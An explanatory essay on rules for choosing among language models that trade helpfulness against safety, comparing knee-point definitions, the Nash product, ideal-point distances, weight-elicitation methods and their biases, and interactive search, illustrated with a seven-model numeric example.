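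Chiu and colleagues count it as an advantage that the chooser doesn't have to supply any preferences. But the rule still depends on a value judgement that going from the worst helpfulness score in the family to the best is worth exactly as much as going from the worst safety score to the best. A chooser might agree with that for these seven models, but it is hard to see why they should still agree if the developer adds or drops a model and the worst or best scores change.

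The choice of measurements also affects which model a rule picks. Suppose the developer reports two safety benchmarks that give nearly the same results. Under the net percentage rule, safety now counts twice, the exchange rate falls to about 0.48, and E replaces C as the chosen model.

Since the distance knee is a weighted-sum winner, it can never be D. It also fails badly on a front that curves inwards, where every intermediate model lies inside the line. Heidari and colleagues tried it on a test problem with such a front, and it returned one of the two ends instead of a compromise.

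### Other definitions of a knee

A second definition, which Heidari and colleagues trace to Branke and colleagues, looks for the sharpest bend. For each model, find the slope of the front on either side, meaning the scaled safety lost per unit of scaled helpfulness gained. The bend is

θ = arctan(slope towards the more helpful neighbour) − arctan(slope towards the less helpful neighbour).

At C the slopes are 3.51 and 0.53, which gives angles of 74 and 28 degrees and a bend of 46 degrees. E comes second with 25 degrees. D's bend is negative because the front has a dent there. After the developer removes A and rescales, C still has the sharpest bend, at 40 degrees against E's 29, so this rule still picks C, while the distance rule switches to E.

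The angle method's own weakness is that its result depends on the units. If the developer reports helpfulness out of 10 instead of 100 and doesn't rescale the axes, the sharpest bend is at F. Chiu and colleagues also point out that the method only suits problems with two objectives.

Branke and colleagues' other proposal is to measure how much a chooser would miss each model. Let λ be the weight on scaled helpfulness, so that model x has the total U(x, λ) = λh + (1 − λ)s. The *marginal utility* of x is

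U(x, λ) − (the highest total among the other models), if x has the highest total, and 0 otherwise.

The knee is the model with the largest average marginal utility when λ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the example, C averages 0.0115 and E 0.0038. Removing A changes these averages to 0.0122 and 0.0056, so C is still chosen under this rule too.

However, this rule penalises models that have close substitutes. Suppose the developer adds a near-copy of C at (75.5, 84.3). A chooser who lost C could take the copy and be almost as well off, so C's average falls to about 0.0015 and E, which is quite different from C, becomes the knee.

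A third group of definitions compares gains with losses directly. Braun (2018), in *Scalarized Preferences in Multi-objective Optimization*, describes one called *trade-off utility*. It compares a model with each alternative and divides the most the model gives up on any objective by the most it gains on any objective. The highest of these ratios is the model's score, and the model with the lowest score wins. C's highest ratio is 0.75, because choosing it over E gives up 0.26 of scaled safety for 0.35 of scaled helpfulness. Every other model scores above 1, so the rule picks C. With two scaled objectives, this rule always agrees with the distance rule, since the ratio is below 1 exactly when the model has a higher h + s than the alternative. It therefore switches to E when A is removed.

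One variant of this idea, in *Knee Point Identification Based on Trade-Off Utility* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2020), compares each point with its neighbours instead of the whole front. Another, in *Theory and Algorithms for Finding Knees* (Shukla, Braun and Schmeck, 2013), lets the user set a threshold for how pronounced a knee must be. In the example, a chooser who leaves C for E gives up only 1.33 times what they gain. If the user required a factor of 2 for every move away from a knee, the family would have no knee.

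A more recent definition considers how far the best solution's scores move when the weights change slightly, and picks the point where the largest of these movements is smallest. This makes sense for a smooth front, but with seven separate models, the scores don't move until the weights change enough for another model to become the best. The nearest equivalent is the model that stays best over the widest range of weights, which is C.

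### Nearest to the ideal

Another family of rules picks the model closest to the *ideal point*, which combines the best score on each objective. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a study of language models' responses to national security and public safety prompts, plots how often each model complies with harmful requests against how often it refuses harmless ones. No model falls in the corner nearest the ideal, with under 15 percent harmful compliance and under 2 percent needless refusal. Solar Open, a Korean model, does well on the first measure but refuses about 19 percent of harmless requests, while some other Korean models do the reverse.

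In the example, the ideal point is (80, 98), or (1, 1) on the scaled axes. The ordinary straight-line distance to it is

√((1 − h)² + (1 − s)²).

C's distance is 0.3818 and D's is 0.3825. If D's measured safety were 87.1 percent instead of 87, the rule would pick D. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of that measurement is about 1.1 points, so the rule's choice between C and D is little better than chance.

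Two other ways of measuring distance give clearer answers, but they pick different models. Adding the two shortfalls favours C, with 0.47 against D's 0.54. Counting only the larger shortfall favours D, with 0.29 against C's 0.37. The choice between a model at 84 percent safety and one at 87 therefore depends on the distance measure, which few people will have opinions about. Without A, all three measures pick E.

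### The Nash product

The Nash product comes from bargaining theory, where it divides the gains from an agreement between people who could each walk away. Measure how far each model is above the worst score on each objective, and multiply the results. In the example, this is

(H − 40) × (S − 60).

C scores 36 × 24 = 864, D scores 810 and E scores 748. A and G score zero because each has the worst score on one objective. Heidari and colleagues use the same quantity, the area of the rectangle between a model and the worst point, to define a knee. On the front that curves inwards, this rule picked a point near the middle, whereas the distance rule picked an end.

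If the developer drops A, the worst safety becomes 74 and the formula becomes (H − 40) × (S − 74). C then scores 360, D 390 and E 440, so E wins.

In bargaining, though, the starting point is what each side gets if the talks fail, not the worst outcome listed. A developer could use the scores of the model it already has in service. If that model scored (60, 70), C would gain 16 on helpfulness and 14 on safety, for a product of 224, compared with 170 for D, 76 for B and 48 for E. A, F and G would be out, because each is worse than the current model on one objective. Removing A would then change nothing. This seems a clear improvement, though the choice would depend on which model the developer released last.

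### Units and unwanted models

It seems reasonable to require that any automatic rule make the same choice if the units change or if a model it didn't choose is removed. Braun checks a range of rules against both requirements.

He proves that the Nash product picks the same model however the developer stretches or shifts each objective's scale. Multiplying the raw scores, without subtracting the worst ones, is unaffected by stretching but can be affected by shifting. Plain sums, the largest-shortfall rule and trade-off utility are unaffected by shifting, but are unaffected by stretching only if every objective stretches by the same factor. The distance knee, like the Nash product, is unaffected by either change, because the line between the extremes moves with the scale. If the developer divides every helpfulness score by ten, their range also shrinks by a factor of ten and the winner stays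 the same.

Braun calls the second property *contraction consistency*. His example is aircraft wing design, where engineers may discover after the search that they can't manufacture some of the options. It would be odd if removing those changed the choice among the rest. A weighted sum with fixed weights has this property. The Nash product has it only if the removal leaves the worst scores unchanged, and the largest-shortfall rule only if it leaves the best scores unchanged. Rescaling each objective to run from 0 to 1 makes any of Braun's rules independent of units, but then removing an unchosen model can change even a weighted sum's choice.

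These demands conflict because a rule that ignores the units still needs some way to compare a point of helpfulness with a point of safety. If the chooser doesn't supply one, the rule can only get it from the family itself. Multiplying the raw scores avoids relying on the family, and picks C with or without A, but only because it treats zero as meaningful on both scales, which is true of a safety rate but not of a reward model's score. Adding 100 to every helpfulness score wouldn't change a reward model's rankings, but it would give E the highest product.

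Bargaining theory offers an argument for letting unchosen options affect the choice. A party that can contribute more shouldn't receive less. Braun formulates an equivalent for objectives, under which a rise in the best attainable score on one objective should also raise that score in the chosen solution. He offers it as an incentive to look for improvements. But he also remarks that objectives are not humans. This seems decisive here, because the idea that someone who contributes more may deserve a larger share doesn't apply to a helpfulness score.

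The proofs about units don't cover a change in how the developer compares measurements. F fails on 3 percent of harmful requests and E on 6 percent, which the developer could treat as a difference of 3 percentage points or as a halving of failures. If the developer uses the logarithm of the failure rate, so that every halving counts equally, the distance knee still picks C, but the Nash product and the straight-line distance to the ideal both now pick E.

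Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp suggest a fix for the dependence on extreme models. Near the ends of a front, a small gain on one objective often requires a large loss on the other, so they cap the acceptable ratio of loss to gain and use the most extreme models within the cap as the new ends. In the example, going from B to A gains 1 point of helpfulness but loses 14 of safety, and going from F to G gains 1 point of safety but loses 12 of helpfulness. On the scaled axes, these ratios are about 15 to 1 and 11 to 1. A cap of 10 excludes A and G, which makes B and F the new ends and C the knee.

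A cap handles the model that refuses everything, which is the sort of case it is meant for, but the result is still arbitrary. A cap of 13 would exclude A but keep G, making E the knee, while a cap of 15 would keep both and make C the knee again. Someone has to choose the cap, and they could choose an exchange rate instead.

The dependence on extremes is more of a problem for language models than it appears from the arithmetic. Flaws in the reward models probably distort the scores most at the extremes, and a developer, or a team within it, can steer a supposedly neutral rule by deciding how far toward each extreme to train. Sampling error is less of a worry, since A's safety would have to be more than 9 points higher than measured before the distance knee moved.

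### Is a knee a good default?

The usual argument for choosing a knee is that it is the best choice at many exchange rates, so it is a sensible pick when nobody knows the right rate. Heidari and colleagues say that a chooser with no prior knowledge of the problem will often pick it. The example partly supports this argument. If the weight λ on scaled helpfulness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, C is the best model 35 percent of the time, E 19 percent, and no other model more than 16 percent. C is therefore the model most likely to be best, but another model is better about two times in three.

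We can make the argument more precise by comparing the models' average totals over all the weights. A model's total is λh + (1 − λ)s, so its average is (h + s)/2, which is 0.77 for C, 0.73 for D and 0.72 for E. Somebody who thinks all weights are equally likely, and wants the best average result, should therefore pick C, the distance knee. The same reasoning justifies this choice for any family with two objectives.

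A more cautious person might instead want to limit the worst case, which for any model is that only one objective turns out to matter. If only safety matters, C falls 0.37 short of the best model. D's worst shortfall is 0.29, the lowest in the family. So someone who doesn't know the weights could reasonably choose C or D, depending on their attitude to risk, and D isn't a knee under any of the definitions above.

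Both versions assume that all the scaled weights are equally likely, and the scale depends on which models are in the family. With all seven models, this implies a 50% chance that the right exchange rate is above 0.95. Removing A lowers that threshold to 0.62, but deleting a model shouldn't change a developer's beliefs about what people value.

A simpler objection is that preferences are hardly ever completely unknown. A developer who is sure that a point of helpfulness is worth less than 0.7 points of safety can rule out C. A knee rule doesn't use that information. If the seven models had the same pairs of scores for a children's tutoring app and a research tool for toxicologists, the rule would pick the same model for both.

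### Fronts with no clear knee

A knee rule will usually return a model even when the front has no knee. On a perfectly straight front, every model is at distance zero from the line joining the two ends. The Nash product and the straight-line distance to the ideal pick the middle of such a front only because of its position, since the trade-off between objectives is the same at every point. Braun proves that the Nash product never chooses an end of the front when there is a model in between, so an interior pick is not evidence that the front bends there.

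Straight fronts may be common in practice. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, across many ways of training agents, safety and helpfulness fell close to a single downward-sloping line (R² = 0.77). Training for both at once only produced another point along that line, even though the training data contained examples that scored highly on both, often because the agent gathered information and offered the user options before acting. On such a front, the distance rule would tend to pick whichever model noise had pushed furthest out.

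Other fronts have more than one knee. In the example, C and E both stick out, with D in the dent between them, and small details of the family determine which one a knee rule picks. For such cases, Braun suggests finding all the local winners and showing them to the person choosing. That seems a better use of knee rules than relying on them for the final decision. A person could compare C and E in a few minutes without having to look at the other five models.

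Comparisons between definitions would also be more useful if they covered more varied problems. Heidari and colleagues found that the distance and Nash-product knees often lie very close together. But their two-objective test problems came from Branke and colleagues' paper on finding knees, so they could be expected to have obvious ones. The definitions gave different answers on the problem whose front curves inwards.

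### Knees in language-model research

*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) applies the idea informally to tuning a language model. The method adds a small trained component to make a model safer, and a setting called β controls how strongly training follows people's preferences. At β = 0.1, about 24 percent of outputs were toxic and perplexity (lower means more fluent text) was about 10.8. At β = 0.3, toxicity halved to about 12 percent and perplexity rose to about 13.2. At β = 0.7, perplexity rose above 14 with little further gain in safety. The paper calls the middle setting "the knee of the curve".

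The researchers justify the middle setting verbally, saying that the first step improved safety a lot with a "modest" loss of fluency and the second step didn't. This reasonably describes three results, and halving the toxicity may well be worth a 22 percent rise in perplexity. But that is a judgement about how much fluency matters, which the shape of the curve can't settle. With only three settings tested, the middle one is the only possible knee under the distance rule, and people may lean towards the middle of a range of options anyway. The researchers would need to test more settings between 0.1 and 0.7 to find out whether the curve bends at 0.3 or elsewhere.

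## Asking people for weights

A knee rule takes its exchange rate from whichever models are in the family. A developer can instead ask the chooser how much each objective matters and turn the answer into weights. Decision analysts have done this since at least the 1970s, and researchers have run many experiments on how well it works. Nearly all of these experiments are about flats, cars and transport, but the arithmetic is the same for language models.

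### What people are asked

In direct rating, the chooser states how important each objective is. In a 1977 version called SMART (simple multi-attribute rating technique), the chooser ranks the objectives, gives the least important one 10 points and scores the others relative to it. Someone who gives helpfulness 10 and safety 25 rates safety as two and a half times as important. Dividing each score by the total of 35 gives weights of 0.29 and 0.71.

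In swing weighting, the chooser compares specific improvements. They imagine a model with the family's worst score on every objective and pick the objective they would most like to raise to its best level. That improvement gets 100 points, and the chooser rates the others against it. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, asked car buyers how important a swing in performance from 5 to 8 was compared with a swing in style from 4 to 7. For the seven models, the question would be, "If raising safety from 60 to 98 percent is worth 100, what is raising helpfulness from 40 to 80 worth?" An answer of 40 gives the same weights as before, 0.29 for helpfulness and 0.71 for safety.

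In pairwise methods, the chooser gives ratios between two objectives at a time. *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) describes the best-worst method, which uses a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme preference). The chooser compares the most important objective with each of the others, then compares each of the others with the least important one. Suppose the developer also measures brevity, and the chooser says safety is 2 times as important as helpfulness and 8 times as important as brevity, and helpfulness is 4 times as important as brevity. These answers are consistent and give weights of 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13. If the last answer were 3 instead of 4, no set of weights would fit all three answers. The method would then use the weights that minimize the largest mismatch, which are about 0.63, 0.29 and 0.08.

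An analyst can also ask for the exchange rate directly: "How much safety would you give up to raise helpfulness from 62 to 72?" An answer of 3.8 percentage points means k is 0.38.

### Twice as important as what?

Three people could agree that "safety matters twice as much as helpfulness" and still mean different things, because the statement leaves out how much of each is being compared. If the first means that one point of safety is worth two points of helpfulness, k is 0.5 and E is the best model. The second might picture safety running from 0 to 100 percent and helpfulness from 60 to 80, and mean that the whole safety range is worth twice the whole helpfulness range. Their k is 2.5, which selects C. If the third makes the same comparison but pictures safety running from 90 to 98 and helpfulness from 0 to 80, their k is 0.05, which selects G.

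Swing weighting avoids this by stating the ranges. If the chooser says that the full swing in safety is worth r times the full swing in helpfulness, then

k = (safety range) / (r × helpfulness range).

With all seven models, the ranges are 38 and 40. If a chooser gives a ratio of 2.5, k is 38 / (2.5 × 40), or 0.38, which selects E. If the developer removes A, the ranges shrink to 24 and 39. The chooser's ratio is still 2.5, but k falls to 0.25, which selects F. Users lose 10 points of helpfulness and gain 3 points of safety.

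The chooser should have lowered the ratio, because the swing in safety is now much smaller. To keep k at 0.38, they would have to lower it from 2.5 to 1.62. Any ratio below about 2.05 would keep E, so about half of that adjustment would be enough.

### Do people adjust?

People mostly adjust their weights too little when an attribute's range changes. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, had 24 psychology students use SMART to evaluate flats and sites for a natural gas plant. The students then repeated the task with a different range on one attribute, such as 0 to 15 break-ins a year instead of 0 to 20. The researchers instructed them to take ranges into account, but they didn't adjust their weights appropriately. In a second experiment with a simple choice of cars, the researchers doubled one range and asked directly whether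 the weights should change, and most students said no.

Later researchers measured the shortfall with an index that is 0 if people don't change their weights and 1 if they adjust them exactly as the theory requires. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested two methods and found that people adjusted too little with both, though a regression procedure did better than direct ratio judgements. Monat gives their average index as 0.34, with a range from 0.17 to 0.75.

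The method of asking makes a large difference to how sensitive weights are to attribute ranges. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. By Monat's account, the sensitivity index was 0.12 for direct importance ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off questions. Fischer's explanation is that people take ranges into account when the question makes them compare one improvement with another. Lin (2013) supports this in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, which found that direct ratios and the analytic hierarchy process, a pairwise method, were significantly less sensitive to ranges than swing weights and trade-offs.

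If we treat the index as the fraction of the required ratio change that people actually make, these differences are large enough to change which model is chosen when A is removed.

| Index | Ratio stated after A is removed | k | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (direct rating) | 2.39 | 0.26 | F |
| 0.34 (von Nitzsch and Weber's average) | 2.20 | 0.28 | F |
| 0.62 (swing weighting) | 1.95 | 0.31 | E |
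| 1 (full adjustment) | 1.62 | 0.38 | E |

Swing weighting only just gives the right answer here. Trade-off questions account for attribute ranges slightly better, but Fischer found that they gave more weight to the most important attribute than the other two methods did. Without knowing people's true weights, it is hard to tell which method gives that attribute the wrong weight.

### Fixed scales

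These results could also reflect a fault in the task. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that people have plausible ranges in mind when they rate importance, and see no reason to change their weights just because the list of options changed. On this view the students were being sensible, since their concern about break-ins didn't depend on which five flats they were shown.

Monat therefore proposes changing the scales instead of the weights. The chooser draws on their own experience to name a terrible and an excellent level of each objective, which become 0 and 10 on its scale. Suppose our chooser names 50 and 100 percent for safety and 30 and 90 percent for helpfulness, and rates the safety range as 2.5 times as important as the helpfulness range. Then k is 50 / (2.5 × 60), or 0.33, and the chooser picks E whether or not A is in the family.

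Monat tested this on 42 graduate students and staff choosing between three cars priced within $200 of each other. With fixed scales and importance ratings, all of them ranked the middle car above the cheapest. With swing weights and scales that ran from the worst car to the best, 6 of the 42 ranked the cheapest car above the middle one. Monat counts this as an error, because the middle car cost only $100 more and was at least as good on everything else. But it was only one mile per gallon and one style point better, so a buyer who would rather keep the $100 isn't obviously mistaken. Monat also designed the test around the case where swing weighting was most likely to do badly, in which a heavily weighted attribute barely varies. The two methods agreed on the best car for all but one person.

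Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's "intuitive range" were no better than weights based on other ranges. Monat replies that they never asked people for the ends of that range. Fixed scales seem a good idea for a safety rate, since most people can say what 50 percent means. They are harder to use with reward-model scores, because few people know whether a helpfulness score of 1.9 is excellent. A chooser may then have only the range of scores among the available models as a guide, which might even make people better at adjusting their weights to that range. In one set of six experiments that Monat reviews, people responded substantially to the range in only one, which used arbitrary scales that they couldn't relate to anything they knew.

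### Splitting one objective into several

The list of objectives also affects the weights. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, summarise work by Jacobi and Hobbs from 2007 on *splitting bias*. When an analyst divides an attribute into parts and asks for a weight on each, the parts together get more weight than the undivided attribute would have. Jacobi and Hobbs think this happens because people start with equal weights for every item on the list and then don't adjust them enough.

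Suppose a chooser cares equally about the full swings in helpfulness and safety, but the developer asks for separate weights on two safety scores that rise and fall together. Weighting all three scores equally would give safety two thirds of the weight instead of half and select E instead of C, as the duplicate safety benchmark did under the net percentage rule. For C to win again, the chooser would have to move more than half of the extra weight back to helpfulness.

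This is a practical problem for developers, who often have many safety benchmarks and only a few measures of helpfulness. A simple precaution is to ask first for the weight on safety as a whole, then how to divide it. If the chooser also rates the parts separately and their total differs from the overall weight, the developer can show them both figures and ask which they meant.

### The number people start from

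People who estimate a quantity tend to stay too close to the first number they see, which psychologists call *anchoring*. This can happen with weighting methods because they give people a starting number. People start at 10 and work up in SMART, and start at 100 and work down in swing weighting. Rezaei and colleagues cite one person who scored the same three attributes 40, 20 and 10 with SMART and 100, 90 and 70 with swing weighting. The most important attribute was therefore four times as important as the least with SMART, but only 1.4 times as important with swing weighting.

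Their own experiment used 146 university students and graduates in Tehran who already knew these methods. Each participant weighted cost, time, environmental impact and comfort for a choice between four kinds of public transport, using SMART, swing weighting and the best-worst method in random order. Among the 108 people who named the same most and least important attributes in both SMART and swing weighting, the most important attribute had an average weight of 0.420 with SMART and 0.362 with swing weighting. The least important had an average weight of 0.068 with SMART and 0.128 with swing weighting. These differences are large, at about 0.9 and 1.1 times their standard deviations across participants.

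For the 84 people who also named the same two attributes in the best-worst method, the average weights were as follows.

| Method | Most important | Second | Third | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing weighting | 0.367 | 0.292 | 0.222 | 0.119 |
| SMART | 0.425 | 0.304 | 0.207 | 0.065 |
| Best-worst | 0.555 | 0.240 | 0.144 | 0.061 |

Rezaei and colleagues argue that anchoring makes both SMART and swing weights too even, and that the best-worst method corrects this because it starts from both the most and the least important attributes. The methods clearly give different results, but the claim that the best-worst method is less biased is weaker. Nobody knows these people's true weights, Rezaei invented the method, and the researchers concede that it may exaggerate the top attribute. Some of the gap between SMART and swing weighting may also have nothing to do with anchoring, since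 SMART uses questions about importance in general and swing weighting uses questions about specific improvements. A person with perfectly stable preferences could answer those two kinds of question differently.

How much the starting number matters depends on the family of models. With all seven models, a chooser who gives safety 100 points in swing weighting will get E if they give helpfulness anywhere from about 32 to 75 points, so a starting number that pulled their answer from 40 up to 60 would not change the choice. An analyst can work out this interval before the interview and ask further questions only if the answer falls near either end.

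### Anchoring in value functions

Using a single weight for an objective treats every point of it as worth the same, which may be wrong. Raising safety from 60 to 70 percent might matter more to someone than raising it from 88 to 98. A *value function* records this by giving each level of an objective a value from 0 to 1. To find it, an analyst can ask for the midpoint in value: "At what level x is going from 60 percent to x as good as going from x to 98?" Someone who values every point equally will answer 79, and someone who mostly cares about avoiding the worst models will give a lower number. Repeating the question for the ranges below and above x gives more points on the curve.

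Analysts usually begin by suggesting a midpoint, and Sun and colleagues tested whether the suggestion changes the answer. Their 320 participants, from six European countries, considered flats that differed only in monthly rent (€700 to €1,500) and distance from work (5 to 20 kilometres). Participants in the high-anchor group first said whether a fall in rent from €1,500 to €1,340 or one from €1,340 to €700 would justify a larger increase in commuting distance. They answered a similar question about €1,180 and then named their own midpoint. The low-anchor group saw €860 and €1,020 instead. Two other groups saw one low and one high suggestion, in opposite orders, and a fifth group saw none.

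| Group | Rent midpoint | Distance midpoint | Value of the test flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low anchor | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| No anchor | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Low, then high | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| High, then low | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| High anchor | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

High and low anchors moved the rent midpoint by 7 percent of the range, or about €56 out of €800, a medium-sized effect (0.59 standard deviations). The effect on distance was smaller (0.42 standard deviations). For rent, showing suggestions from both ends or showing none gave intermediate results. For distance, all three remedies gave results close to those of the low anchor. For both rent and distance, people who saw no suggestion answered much like the low-anchor group, so most of the distortion seems to have come from the high anchor.

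The last column is a check on the whole procedure. Participants had earlier adjusted the test flat until they liked it exactly as much as two others, which the design fixed at a value of 0.5. The test flat's value under the value functions should therefore also have been 0.5, but every group's average was significantly higher, even without an anchor. The high- and low-anchor groups differed by 0.07, which is more than the 0.04 between C and E at equal swing weights. But an anchor would shift the values of several models together, so some of the effect would cancel out.

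Leaving out the suggestion is the simplest remedy and worked about as well as the others. The task is still hard, though. Sun and colleagues excluded 84 of the 404 people who finished the questionnaire because they gave midpoints outside the range or gave the same midpoint three times. People can also anchor on a whole model if an interactive search gives them one as a starting point.

### Equal steps in weight, unequal steps in behaviour

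Even a carefully stated weight may not have the effect the chooser expects when the developer trains a model with it. Suppose a developer raises the weight on helpfulness in the example from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The eleven settings select G once, then F twice, E twice, C three times, B twice and A once. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 changes nothing, but raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 14 points of helpfulness and takes away 10 points of safety.

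Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, offer a way to space the models evenly. As the weight w rises from 0 to 1, the best model's scores move along the front, quickly in some places and slowly in others. Let s(w) be the distance travelled along the front by the time the weight reaches w. The fraction of the front covered is then

Φ(w) = s(w) / s(1).

To get N equal steps, the developer uses the weights at which Φ equals 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1.

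The difficulty is that nobody knows Φ before training the models, so SURF estimates it as training proceeds.

1. Start with evenly spaced weights and train a model at each one for a while.
2. Measure the distance between the scores of neighbouring models, and add up the distances to estimate Φ.
3. Fit a smooth rising curve through the estimates and read off new weights at equal fractions of the total distance.
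4. Blend the new estimate of Φ with the old one, so that one noisy round doesn't move the weights too far, and continue training from the existing models.

For example, suppose models at weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are separated by distances of 1, 1, 6 and 2. Six tenths of the front then lies between 0.5 and 0.75. With straight lines between the points and no blending, the three middle weights would move to about 0.52, 0.63 and 0.73.

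Jiang and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, which they trained to write good summaries that were faithful to the source. They measured unevenness as the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring models divided by the average gap. It fell from 0.65 with evenly spaced weights to 0.30 with SURF, for the same amount of training. The ratio of the longest gap to the shortest fell from 5.89 to 2.93, but the 2.93 has a standard deviation of 5.35, so it is not very reliable. Each measurement used only 64 prompts, and one unusually short gap can make the ratio very large. The results are clearer on a standard test problem where an agent trades treasure against travel time. There the ratio fell from 17.2 to 1.45, with no random variation.

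SURF is useful for training a family of models without large gaps. It can also convert a request such as "70 percent of the way from safest to most helpful" into a training weight. But such a request, like any swing weight, depends on where the two ends are. It also depends on the units of the scores, because they affect distance along the front. Reporting helpfulness out of 10 would change which models count as evenly spaced. The basic version trains on weighted sums, so it can't produce D. A variant in the same paper uses the Tchebyshev rule, which can reach points like D, and improved the spacing on two artificial fronts with dents.

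### Sliders

A slider lets people set a weight and see the result without first expressing importance as a number. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) compared a slider with three other ways of adjusting a chatbot. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it writes. The slider controlled the pattern's strength and direction, so a request for gift ideas could produce cheaper or more luxurious suggestions.

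Each of the 14 participants first rated their preferences from 1 to 10 on four scales, such as budget versus luxury. They then did four planning tasks, each with a different version of the chatbot. One version had the slider. Another was calibrated beforehand in two or three rounds, each time showing a pair of answers and moving towards the one the person preferred. A third adjusted itself during the conversation when the person seemed dissatisfied. The last had no steering, so participants could only type what they wanted. Bo and colleagues then measured how closely the chatbot's answers matched the ratings.

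| Version | Correlation with stated preference | Participants' favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | 0.46 | 6 |
| Calibration from pairs | 0.59 | 3 |
| Learned during conversation | 0.26 (not significant) | 5 |
| Typing only | 0.11 (not significant) | 0 |

The result favours the slider and calibration over typing, but it is weaker than it looks. A correlation of 0.46 among 14 people would not be statistically significant, and the analysis appears to count each conversation turn as a separate observation. The slider also had an advantage because participants had just rated themselves on the same scale and only needed to repeat their answer.

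Calibration's higher score is harder to interpret. The steering strength it set had almost no correlation with what the chatbot wrote (0.04). One participant's calibration mistakenly steered the chatbot strongly toward budget options, and they spent the conversation asking for designer ones. So the answers matched people's preferences partly because people corrected the chatbot in words. Later research infers weights from many more comparisons than two or three.

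Participants did not report being significantly more satisfied with any steered version than with typing, or feeling more in control. Some liked setting the slider themselves, while others preferred to let the chatbot infer what they wanted as they talked.

The study covered matters of taste, where a user can judge the result at a glance. A slider between helpfulness and safety would be harder to judge. Moving it towards helpfulness gives fuller answers straight away, but most people rarely send requests that would reveal the loss of safety. The developer could help by showing measured scores beside the slider, for example that one setting handles 84 percent of harmful requests safely and the next 94 percent.

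## Searching the range step by step

A person who moves a slider, looks at the result and moves it again is doing a simple search. Interactive optimisation methods organise this search into a loop. The software shows the chooser a model and its scores, uses the chooser's reaction to find another model, and repeats until the chooser stops. Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev (2016), in *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, describe two phases that such searches often have, in which choosers first explore to learn what is possible and then refine their choice in the region they liked best.

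The methods differ mainly in what they require. The seven models in the example are few enough to inspect all at once, but the same steps work on a family of hundreds, where inspecting every model is unrealistic.

### Questions that narrow the weights

Zionts and Wallenius (1976) proposed one of the earliest methods in *An Interactive Programming Method for Solving the Multiple Criteria Problem*. The chooser only says yes or no to particular trade-offs and never states a weight. Kaliszewski and Zionts (2004) explain the procedure in *A generalization of the Zionts-Wallenius multiple criteria decision making algorithm*. The software picks starting weights, finds the best option for them, and has the chooser compare it with its neighbours at the corners of the front. Each answer rules out some weights. For example, a chooser who prefers C to E must have an exchange rate k above 0.71.

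Suppose the search starts with equal weights, which select C. Its neighbours are B and E, because D isn't at a corner.

1. "Would you lose 10 points of safety to gain 3 of helpfulness?" The chooser says no, so k is below 3.33.
2. "Would you give up 14 points of helpfulness to gain 10 of safety?" The chooser says yes, so k is below 0.71. The software tries a rate in the remaining range, such as 0.5, and moves to E.
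3. "Would you give up another 10 points of helpfulness to gain 3 of safety?" The chooser says no, so k is above 0.30.

E is the best model at every exchange rate between 0.30 and 0.71, so the search ends after three answers. If two options are too similar to compare, the software instead prompts the chooser to say whether they like the direction of the change.

The chooser can answer quickly and easily, but the search can miss the model they would like best. Suppose someone wants to minimize the larger of the two shortfalls from the family's best scores, 80 and 98. They prefer C to both B and E, so the search ends at C, although they would have preferred D to both C and E. Showing them D wouldn't help the method much.

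No weights fit both answers. *Interactive multicriteria linear programming* describes this problem, which arises because weights only approximate nonlinear preferences. The software then has to drop some of the chooser's answers, which loses information. Zionts and Wallenius later extended their method to a wider class of preferences in *An Interactive Multiple Objective Linear Programming Method*. Kaliszewski and Zionts extended it to curved fronts, but their theory still applies only to fronts without dents, so it doesn't cover D.

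### Naming a hoped-for result

Wierzbicki's *reference point* method, from around 1980, asks for the scores that the chooser hopes for. The hope need not be realistic. The software looks for the model that comes closest to it, using what researchers call an achievement function. If qᵢ is the hoped-for level of objective i and rᵢ is a number that puts the objectives on a common scale, the software chooses the model x that minimises

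the largest of (qᵢ − fᵢ(x)) / rᵢ over all objectives i.

Suppose the chooser hopes for a helpfulness score of 75 and a safety score of 90 percent, a combination that no model in the family offers. The scaling numbers are the ranges of the two scores, 40 for helpfulness and 38 for safety.

| Model | (75 − H) / 40 | (90 − S) / 38 | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.125 | 0.789 | 0.789 |
| B | −0.100 | 0.421 | 0.421 |
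| C | −0.025 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| D | 0.125 | 0.079 | 0.125 |
| E | 0.325 | −0.105 | 0.325 |
| F | 0.575 | −0.184 | 0.575 |
| G | 0.875 | −0.211 | 0.875 |

D wins, although no weighted sum can select it. C's extra helpfulness doesn't make up for its larger safety gap, because each model is judged only by the larger of its two gaps.

In practice, the formula also includes a small multiple of the sum of the gaps, to break ties. A model at (70, 86) would have the same larger gap as D, 0.125, even though D dominates it, and the extra term ensures that D is chosen. Miettinen and Ruiz (2016), in *NAUTILUS Framework*, note that with this term the result is on the Pareto front wherever the reference point is.

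The chooser's hopes can also be too low, as at (65, 80), where C and D both beat the hope on both objectives. The smaller of D's two margins is 0.125 and the smaller of C's is 0.105, so the software again returns D. A chooser who expects too little can therefore still find out that better models exist.

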